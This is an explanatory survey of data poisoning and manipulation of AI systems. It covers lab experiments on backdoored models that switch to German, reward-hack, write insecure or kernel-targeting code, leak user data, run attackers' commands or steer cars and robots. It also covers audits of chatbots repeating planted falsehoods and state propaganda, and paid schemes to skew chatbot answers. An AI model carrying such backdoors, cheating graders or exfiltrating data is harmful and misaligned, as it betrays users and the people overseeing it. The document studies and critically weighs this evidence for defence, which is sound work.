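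The fresh copy never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with 100,000 more lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users. This time the model answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it did not. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

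A list of numbers can, surprisingly, pass a preference for German from one model to another. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and in earlier work it required the two models to start from the same weights. The strengthening effect of clean data is more general. It also appeared with the bird names, which involved no second model, and in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

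In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating the grading of small tasks under an instruction to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, not much higher than the untrained model's 4.3%. When 20% of a training set of the same size was poisoned and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7% under that instruction and 4.5% under a normal one. The rates under the instruction about passing are each run's highest during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

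The researchers explain this with a simple regression. In the German experiment, every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Since the two always occur together, the poisoned examples alone cannot show which one goes with German. The task is more prominent, so linking German to it takes a smaller adjustment, which training favours. The model then uses German when continuing number lists but not in conversation. Clean examples contain the task without German, so only the name can explain the German in the poisoned ones.

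In the formula, L is the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 76%.

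The researchers chose the constants, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72.0% does not test the theory. But the formula does fit other results. It implies that no amount of clean data can make up for too few poisoned examples, and that with only 100 of them L cannot exceed about 6%. In the German experiment, the model needed around 500 poisoned examples. The formula also implies that unrelated clean data does not make the poison more effective. When the researchers replaced the clean examples in the cheating experiment with arithmetic problems, the rate fell to 6.0%.

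So far the effect is known only from small models and fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean text did not affect the gibberish backdoor. If the effect occurs in commercial training, a developer could test a suspicious batch of data alone, find it harmless, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

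### Coding assistants that write flawed code

If a programmer accepts insecure code from a model, the flaw goes into a product and may stay there for years, whatever happens to the model later.

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this work as evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, and Bowen and colleagues note that removal was harder in larger models. The experiment tests how long a backdoor lasts rather than how easily an outsider could create one, because Hubinger and colleagues planted it deliberately and thoroughly.

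Bowen and colleagues tried a similar backdoor with much less data. Most of their 5,000 training examples paired the year 2024 with secure code. The poisoned ones, again at most 100, paired 2025 with code containing a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in the browsers of a website's visitors. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the behaviour, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest dose. The same number of examples had been plenty to teach political slant, so a rule that depends on a date seems to need more.

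An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process can do far better. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test that Mada ran for the security company AISLE on five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models had to repair security flaws in code, and Mada fine-tuned them to add a line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The line only printed "Hacked", but a real attacker would replace it with harmful code.

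All five models added the line in 100% of 613 kernel tasks and in none of 328 other tasks, which included code from other operating systems. They also repaired the original flaw every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30. The trigger was the project itself, which the models identified from file names and coding style, so a security team would have no secret word to search for.

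The perfect scores are limited evidence for several reasons. Even with no false activations in 328 tasks, the true rate could still be close to 1%. The 463 kernel tasks from files that the models had not seen in training came from only four files. The two sample repairs that Mada prints are short and simple and include real kernel file names, so the models may have recognised them more easily than they would in a full-sized project. AISLE also sells protection against this kind of attack.

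In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear gave a cruder demonstration. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its coding style, and found that it kept the new style even when told to return to the old one. She then used ten examples to teach it a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on a computer remotely.

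The model regularly produced the flaw, including on subjects that the ten examples had not covered. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, a figure that Priyadarshini (2026) also reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. This is good evidence that the attack is cheap. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to change, which agrees with the trend that Bowen and colleagues measured. The demonstration is weak evidence about how often the attack works, because "regularly" is not a rate and Antipov does not describe a comparison with the unmodified model. That comparison matters because ordinary coding models also write insecure code.

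In both demonstrations, the attacker also still needs someone else to download and use the modified model. In the same month, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) said there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. It added that nobody has a reliable way to detect such a backdoor, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

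In a case from October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, according to *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026). Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. The gap could come from a deliberate backdoor or from associations the model picked up from ordinary text, and the outputs alone are not enough to tell which.

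Mada argues that a reviewer who only checks whether the original flaw is gone would approve a repair containing the bad code, but it did not test this with reviewers. Anyone who read the whole change would probably notice a stray line that prints "Hacked", but they might miss a subtle weakness.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 30 professional developers programming tasks in a laboratory. Those who used a poisoned assistant resembling ChatGPT were more likely to include insecure code than those who used a poisoned tool that only completed lines, or no tool at all. The sample is small, but the result suggests that experience alone does not protect a programmer who accepts whole blocks of code.

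Automatic scanners can help find flaws that follow a known pattern, both in a model's training data and in the code it writes. Researchers have evaded scans of training data with poisoned data in which the vulnerable code never appears word for word. Scanning the finished code is therefore the safer check, although it will miss flaws that the scanner has no rule for.

### Agents that leak data or run commands

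An agent can act on its own output before a person has read it. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* summarises one of the more systematic studies of poisoned agents. Companies often improve an agent by fine-tuning it on records of tasks that list each page opened and each tool used. The researchers poisoned 2% of such records, and the resulting agents leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

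Researchers tested the agents in two standard simulated environments, one with customer-service tasks and one with working copies of websites. The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks normally.

The researchers also tried two less direct routes. In one, the attacker plants instructions on web pages instead of altering the training records. An agent visits those pages while the developer is collecting the records, and the developer then trains on the agent's bad behaviour. In the other, the developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean records. Both routes worked. Because the backdoor survived fine-tuning in the second, companies that download a model may not be able to rely on their own training to clean it.

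Screening the data, checking the agent's behaviour as it ran, and examining the model's weights were all poor defences. They either failed to reduce the attack's success or raised so many false alarms that a company could hardly use them.

The coding agents of Hu and colleagues ran into trouble through their pretraining data instead. Their success rate of 92.7% allowed 32 attempts at each prompt, so the rate for a single attempt may be much lower. Suppose that every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command on a single attempt. Then

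1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927

which gives a p of about 8%. If some prompts worked better than others, the average would be higher, but 8% is the least that fits the figure. For a chatbot that might be a modest risk. A company whose programmers start an agent hundreds of times a day would probably run the command before lunch.

Several security companies have also built demonstrations. David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin, made a model that behaved normally until it worked on drug development. According to Antipov, it then sent the research data out through the agent's email tool without telling the user. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) is aimed at Western companies that download Chinese models and run them on their own computers to keep their data at home. Running a model locally avoids sending data to a foreign server for processing, but a poisoned agent that can send email can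 still send it there.

slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, describes a similar test by the company ProjectDiscovery. For less than $50 it produced a coding agent that handled every request normally until one phrase made it steal login credentials. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warned that both poisoned data sets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Minnich and colleagues work on security at Microsoft, whose customers use such agents widely.

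A company can try to prevent prompt injection by filtering malicious instructions out of the emails and web pages that an agent reads. Filtering would not stop Kaplan's model, because ordinary work, rather than a malicious instruction, triggers behaviour that is already in its weights. Limiting what the agent can do is a more promising defence. An agent without an email tool cannot email research data to anyone, though it may find another way to send the data if it has unrestricted internet access.

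### Cars and robots

Researchers have also poisoned models that make driving decisions or control robots. Few of these experiments have involved a real machine.

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used everyday objects as triggers for poisoned models that take an image of the road and recommend what the car should do. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, a poisoned model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of tests. Once a model was poisoned, an attacker would need only a balloon at the roadside and would not have to hack the car. The models were responding to images, and no car drove on their advice.

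In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) poisoned the fine-tuning of language models that plan the actions of cars and household robots. They tested the attacks in simulators and on recorded traffic scenes. Trigger words and triggers hidden in material that the system looked up worked almost every time. Triggers that were situations in the surroundings worked in 65% to 90% of cases. The attacks made cars accelerate towards obstacles and household robots put knives on beds.

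In a recorded scene, the other cars and pedestrians do what they did during the recording, whatever the model decides. The experiment can show that the model chose to accelerate, but not whether the pedestrian would have jumped clear. In a simulator, they can react to the model's choices, but the traffic and physics are only approximations.

Newer robots often use a single model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) attacked models of this kind. On standard simulated tasks, the trigger made the robot's movements go wrong almost every time, while its performance without the trigger hardly changed. Such a failure is mostly a nuisance when a robot is putting a cup on a shelf, but it would be worse in a machine that lifts patients or handles chemicals.

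*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 instructions on a real robot arm, with control systems based on four different vision models. The researchers inserted a backdoored component into the robot's control software and could then make the arm handle the wrong object or stall. Inserting the component takes much more access than planting data, so the experiment is better evidence about what a compromised robot might do than about how an attacker would compromise one.

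All these results concern the model, not a complete vehicle or factory. A car may have a separate emergency brake that uses radar and works independently of the language model. An industrial arm may stop when a person enters its work area. Such systems could prevent many of the accidents if they do not depend on the same poisoned model to detect danger.

### From text to action

People have fewer chances to prevent harm as a model's output moves from text to action. A harmful answer hurts no one until somebody follows it. Insecure code does damage only if a programmer accepts it and an attacker then finds and exploits the flaw. An agent that emails out a customer's records does the harm as soon as it sends them, and if a car accelerates towards a pedestrian, somebody has only a second or two to brake.

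The measurements become more clear-cut as the experiments move from lost safeguards to agents and machines. Bowen and colleagues needed an AI judge to decide how harmful or biased an answer was, and such judges make mistakes, whereas researchers can check directly whether an agent sent the email. But the test conditions also become more artificial, because researchers cannot give a poisoned agent real customer data or put a poisoned car on a public road. The rates of 80% or more for agents and vehicles come from test environments that mostly lacked the permissions, alarms and mechanical safeguards of a real workplace or road.

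The experiments also differ in how much access they assume the attacker has, and those with high success rates often assume a lot. Mada and Paxton-Fear chose all the fine-tuning data themselves. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining text, which is closer to what an outsider could do, and their attack may have succeeded in only about 8% of attempts. A more informative experiment would give a company's staff an agent with a harmless backdoor, keep its normal permissions and security controls in place, and count how many of the planted commands got through.

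## Tests of public chatbots with planted falsehoods and propaganda

Public chatbots have millions of users, unlike the models in laboratory experiments, but outsiders cannot inspect their training data or full search results. Some testers plant a falsehood themselves, so they at least know where it started. Others ask the chatbots about falsehoods that somebody else has spread, usually propaganda.

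### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania to test whether chatbots would filter out obvious nonsense. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two fake studies. The team posted the studies on a preprint server, where scientists share work that other experts have not yet reviewed.

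Anyone who read the studies should have realized they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The listed funders included the Galactic Triad, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one study stated that the whole paper was made up.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some questions named the disease, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. The answers to the second group are more worrying, because a real patient would not know the name. Some scientists also cited the fake studies, apparently without reading them.

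The timing suggests that the chatbots found the disease through retrieval. At most a few months passed between the first posts and the April answers, and developers usually need longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. The invented name also made retrieval easier, since a search for it could return only the team's own pages. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data travels through a model, but the test could not distinguish training from retrieval, because the same pages were open to search engines and to the crawlers that collect training text. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would have helped distinguish them.

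The preprint server has since removed both studies, which keeps them out of new searches but does not change the papers that cited them or any copy already in a training set. Publicity has probably done more to correct the chatbots, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and a search for it should bring up news about the hoax. A real attacker's falsehood would get no publicity until somebody noticed it.

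### A wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television showed a commercial version of the same trick. The testers invented a wristband, the Apollo-9, and promoted it with paid software and a few online articles. Chatbots were recommending it within hours or days. The method is part of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of publishing material designed to make AI systems mention or recommend something.

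The route is clearer in this test. The chatbots must have found the articles by searching, because no developer can gather new text, train a large model on it and release the result within hours. Deleting the articles should therefore end the recommendations quickly, but someone has to discover the problem first. Customers who tried to buy an Apollo-9 would soon learn that it did not exist, but buyers of a real wristband might never learn that it could not measure blood sugar as promised.

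Osmanovic Thunström and the television testers both chose names that appeared nowhere else on the web. Their results show how easily a few pages can supply a chatbot's answers about a subject that nothing else covers. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker could change what a chatbot says about a well-documented subject, which a government would need to do to change how people see a war.

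### The Pravda network

The most closely studied attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, credits the French agency Viginum with exposing it in February 2024, under the name Portal Kombat. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes hundreds of sites that rely heavily on machine translation and have targeted more than 80 countries and regions. (DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

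The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, estimated that these sites publish about three million articles a year and found that they have almost no genuine visitors, as Riddle, a journal on Russian affairs, reports. The group concluded that the articles were meant mainly for AI systems. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with propaganda so that chatbots learn it or retrieve it.

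In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the audit that made the network widely known. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33% of the time. They tested the chatbots on 15 narratives that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025).

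Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, as evidence of intent. Dougan told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". The remark is decent evidence that some propagandists want to influence chatbots, but it does little to show that they have succeeded, because people who depend on officials for support have good reason to exaggerate their results.

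### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They repeated each question four times in each city because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network. Only four answers used such a site to support a false claim.

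The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard's audit. Three more covered well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. NewsGuard's questions led to 14 of the 34 citations, the questions about obscure details led to the other 20, and the questions about well-known claims led to none.

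But the questions cannot explain the whole gap. Of the 416 answers, 160 were to NewsGuard's five questions. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, the false-answer rate on those questions would have been only 13%.

Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the false claim, so an answer that named the person who made the claim and said nobody had confirmed it did not count. They argue that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders cannot rescore the answers. It also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out, including Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat, and these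 may have done worse.

The 5% average also combines very different results for the four chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and the other three together gave seven false answers out of 312, or about 2%. Copilot made nearly all the citations of Pravda sites, and close to a third of its answers included one. Most of those answers cast doubt on the claim. But among the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one source among "conflicting reports".

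### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than grooming does. A data void is a subject with little reliable material, so poor sources dominate the answers. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in reply to all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. An ordinary user would see the propaganda only after asking a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed. They add that exaggerating the danger could do harm, because alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable news and increase support for repressive policies.

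This is a good argument against the claim that propaganda is widespread in chatbots' answers, but a weaker one against grooming, because anyone trying to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. We would expect citations to appear only in reply to obscure questions if the network were exploiting data voids, but also if the voids were accidental and its operators had never thought about AI. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose.

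An easy way to create a data void, a topic with little reliable coverage, is to invent an event. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media said Russia had captured. GDI says the capture did not happen, and news organisations rarely report on villages that have not fallen. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the French model Mistral Large answered yes without any warning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and the answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

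GDI built all its questions around such voids. Depending on the scoring, an auditor could honestly report any of three figures from its results as the rate at which a chatbot "repeats propaganda". Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%. But among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, which is about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers.

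The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Search systems can block the sites if the problem is a known network, but if good information is lacking, someone has to publish it. GDI tried blocking 191 sites in a small test with Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a real improvement, but blocking a site does not supply the missing facts, and other sites may carry the same story.

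### Larger audits in 2026

Later audits have produced different figures. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, from any source, and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. A test on a single obscure claim can produce a much higher rate. In August 2025, The Decoder reports, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and six repeated the invented insult as fact.

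The think tank Demos looked at a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, and another 31% used its narratives without naming the source. Only 52% directly rebutted the claims.

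NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. In one question of the second kind, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. An answer passed only if it began by correcting the falsehood, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. Six popular chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time.

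The remaining quarter included muddled answers as well as complete failures. Asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI wrongly attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that the story had not been officially confirmed. NPR counted this against the chatbot, which seems fair, since many readers would have stopped reading by then.

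NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots' answers left the false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines place above their links did worse than the links. Comparing chatbots with search engines is more useful for judging harm than a failure rate alone, because someone who does not ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, which can also turn up propaganda.

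The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026), found the lowest rates. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from propaganda, the answers agreed with it less than 10% of the time, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did present the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

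Audits report different failure rates more because of which questions they ask than how many. A tester who looks for a chatbot's weak spots will find a high failure rate there, while one who samples a whole subject will find a low average, so GDI's 70% and Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10% can both be right. Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. Sample size alone cannot be the reason, since a small sample is as likely to give too low a figure as too high a one. Alyukov and colleagues, for example, asked only 13 questions and found a rate of 5%.

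To estimate harm, we would also need to know how often people ask the questions that chatbots get wrong. Google told NPR that the test questions were rare and did not represent normal use. That may well be true, but only the companies have the data to show it. Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish totals. Even those totals would not be enough to tell whether readers believed the answers. Researchers have to study that with experiments on persuasion.

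### The language of the question

Most of these audits used English. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study by NATO's centre for strategic communications, tested whether the language made a difference in Latvia, where many people speak Russian. For ten weeks around the parliamentary election of October 2026, the centre put the same questions to four AI search assistants in Latvian, Russian and English, and collected 18,263 answers. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

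The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those hostile citations. The assistants relied far more on sources that operate openly, such as Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik, according to a summary in Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). They cited bb.lv most often, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Hostile citations did not become more common before the election, so the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign.

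These results count against grooming by the Pravda network, but they don't fully fit the data-void explanation either. The chatbots cited hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects. Up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited at least one, although there is plenty of reliable material on that subject, perhaps less of it in Russian. During Sweden's election the same year, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile state-linked sources, compared with less than 1% in Arabic or Somali. A general shortage of good material in minority languages would have affected the Arabic and Somali answers too.

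The assistants' designs also mattered. In Russian, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of answers and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%, although both could search the same web. Greene and Shapiro, however, found that Gemini cited no Kremlin domains. The Latvian researchers asked their questions in Russian and used a wider definition of hostile sources, which included outlets that a state influences but does not own. A company that tested its product only in English, against a list of state-owned sites, could easily have missed the problem.

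Most answers to factual questions in the Latvian study were accurate, and some used Russian sources for harmless details, such as how Latvia's electoral system works, so citing a Russian source did not in itself make an answer false. But readers could rarely tell when a source was hostile state media. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile outlets identified them as such. The study does not show that any of this affected the vote.

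Two other audits counted sources rather than false claims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages, and almost one-fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. Questions slanted in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such citations. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. This access is a serious problem for enforcing the sanctions, but a user who asks for an RT article and gets one has not necessarily been misled.

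### Has the propaganda reached training data?

The audits described so far mostly concern chatbots that search the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines how Pravda articles can enter training data through Common Crawl, the public web archive. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab's evidence supports the claim that the material is now available to developers who don't filter it out, which is narrower than its conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". Each monthly release of the archive contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 is a tiny share, although it could be a large share of the text on some obscure claim. DFRLab also could not properly test whether a model had learned the articles, because it used a large open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training text ended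 in December 2023, before the network published most of them.

The results with older propaganda were mixed. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or each article may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it. A model that can reproduce an RT article will not necessarily present its claims as true when a user asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

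Luck and web design also matter. Many sites built by Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, show their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it saved empty pages from those sites.

Some developers already filter out known propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, reports that the developers removed EU-sanctioned websites and the Pravda network from their data in every language. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses competing views on some subjects, so the text that remains online gives a false impression of agreement. Russian-language text would give this impression even without any attempt to influence AI models.

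### State media in training data

The best evidence that government control of the press affects models through their training comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a study in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, and searched for overlapping passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set made from web text. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as almost 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

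Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the known sites would miss most of the copies.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it. They gave models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases correctly, at least as often as common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had probably seen the state articles' phrases in training.

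To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on little Chinese text, using Chinese documents. They then gave it ordinary fine-tuning in English. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web text and unscripted articles from state-controlled media had the same effect, but a weaker one. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

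This experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in a commercial product. The model had been trained on little Chinese, so a few thousand articles made up a large part of its Chinese training text. A leading commercial model is trained on far more, including Chinese text that the state did not write.

The researchers therefore asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other subjects they chose it about half the time, so the model was not more positive about everything in Chinese.

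The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, and asked about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power. The researchers report on the political science site Good Authority that a later test with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries found the same pattern. These are only correlations, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text they put online. The Llama experiment strengthens the case that training data explains the pattern.

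This is not data poisoning in the strict sense, since governments wrote most of the material for human readers. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on AI has so far been unintentional, but they warn that states now have a reason to seek it. This influence is also harder to correct than the Pravda network's false stories, because a flattering answer about a government may not contain a single false sentence for a fact-checker to disprove.

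The researchers repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and the answers in Chinese were again more favourable. This slant could damage shared trust in honest information. Under the official Chinese definition of social stability, however, the threat would be the original Llama model's answer that China is an autocracy.

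## Recorded incidents and the trade in manipulated answers

People manipulated chatbots in public before today's large models existed. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned partly from what they told it. Users soon got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. On 25 March Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and confirmed that it had taken Tay offline. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally released Tay again on 30 March while testing it, and Tay posted some messages about drugs.

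Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a doubtful example of poisoning, although people often cite it as one. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that some of Tay's hateful messages came from users telling it to repeat a sentence. Repeating a sentence on request involves no learning, and the messages alone don't show how many of the others came from learning. The known damage was offence to readers and embarrassment for Microsoft.

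Tay's users had little to gain except amusement. In many of the cases from 2025 and 2026, the people involved had something to sell.

### Paying to appear in the answer

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is not illegal in itself. A company that publishes accurate information where chatbots will find it is advertising, much as companies have long done with search engines. The competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, classify invented rankings, scores and expert reviews as poisoning rather than optimisation. They add that a seller can mislead chatbots without an obvious falsehood, by repeating a few favourable facts and leaving out the rest.

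Wang Dingtao, an official at a digital industry association in Beijing, described a typical job to Beijing Youth Daily (2026). The GEO firm and its client choose which chatbots to target and which questions customers are likely to ask. The firm then writes articles about the product's features and uses, and publishes them on suitable sites. It asks the chatbots these questions before and after the campaign. The campaign has succeeded if the brand was missing from the first answers and appears in the later ones.

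This is a poor test of whether the campaign worked, because chatbots' answers vary anyway. Chen and Zhu recommend repeating the questions many times over a longer period and comparing the answers with records of what the firm published and when.

Wang said that the most eager customers are smaller brands that cannot afford to advertise on large platforms, and makers of health products, cosmetics and household appliances. These products have high profit margins and loose industry standards. The March 2026 broadcast on Chinese state television that featured the invented wristband also exposed abuses including fake doctors supposedly from leading hospitals and false reviews that influenced purchases of coffee machines. The coffee machines are closer to real consumer harm than the wristband because customers could buy one, but nobody has published how many did or what they lost.

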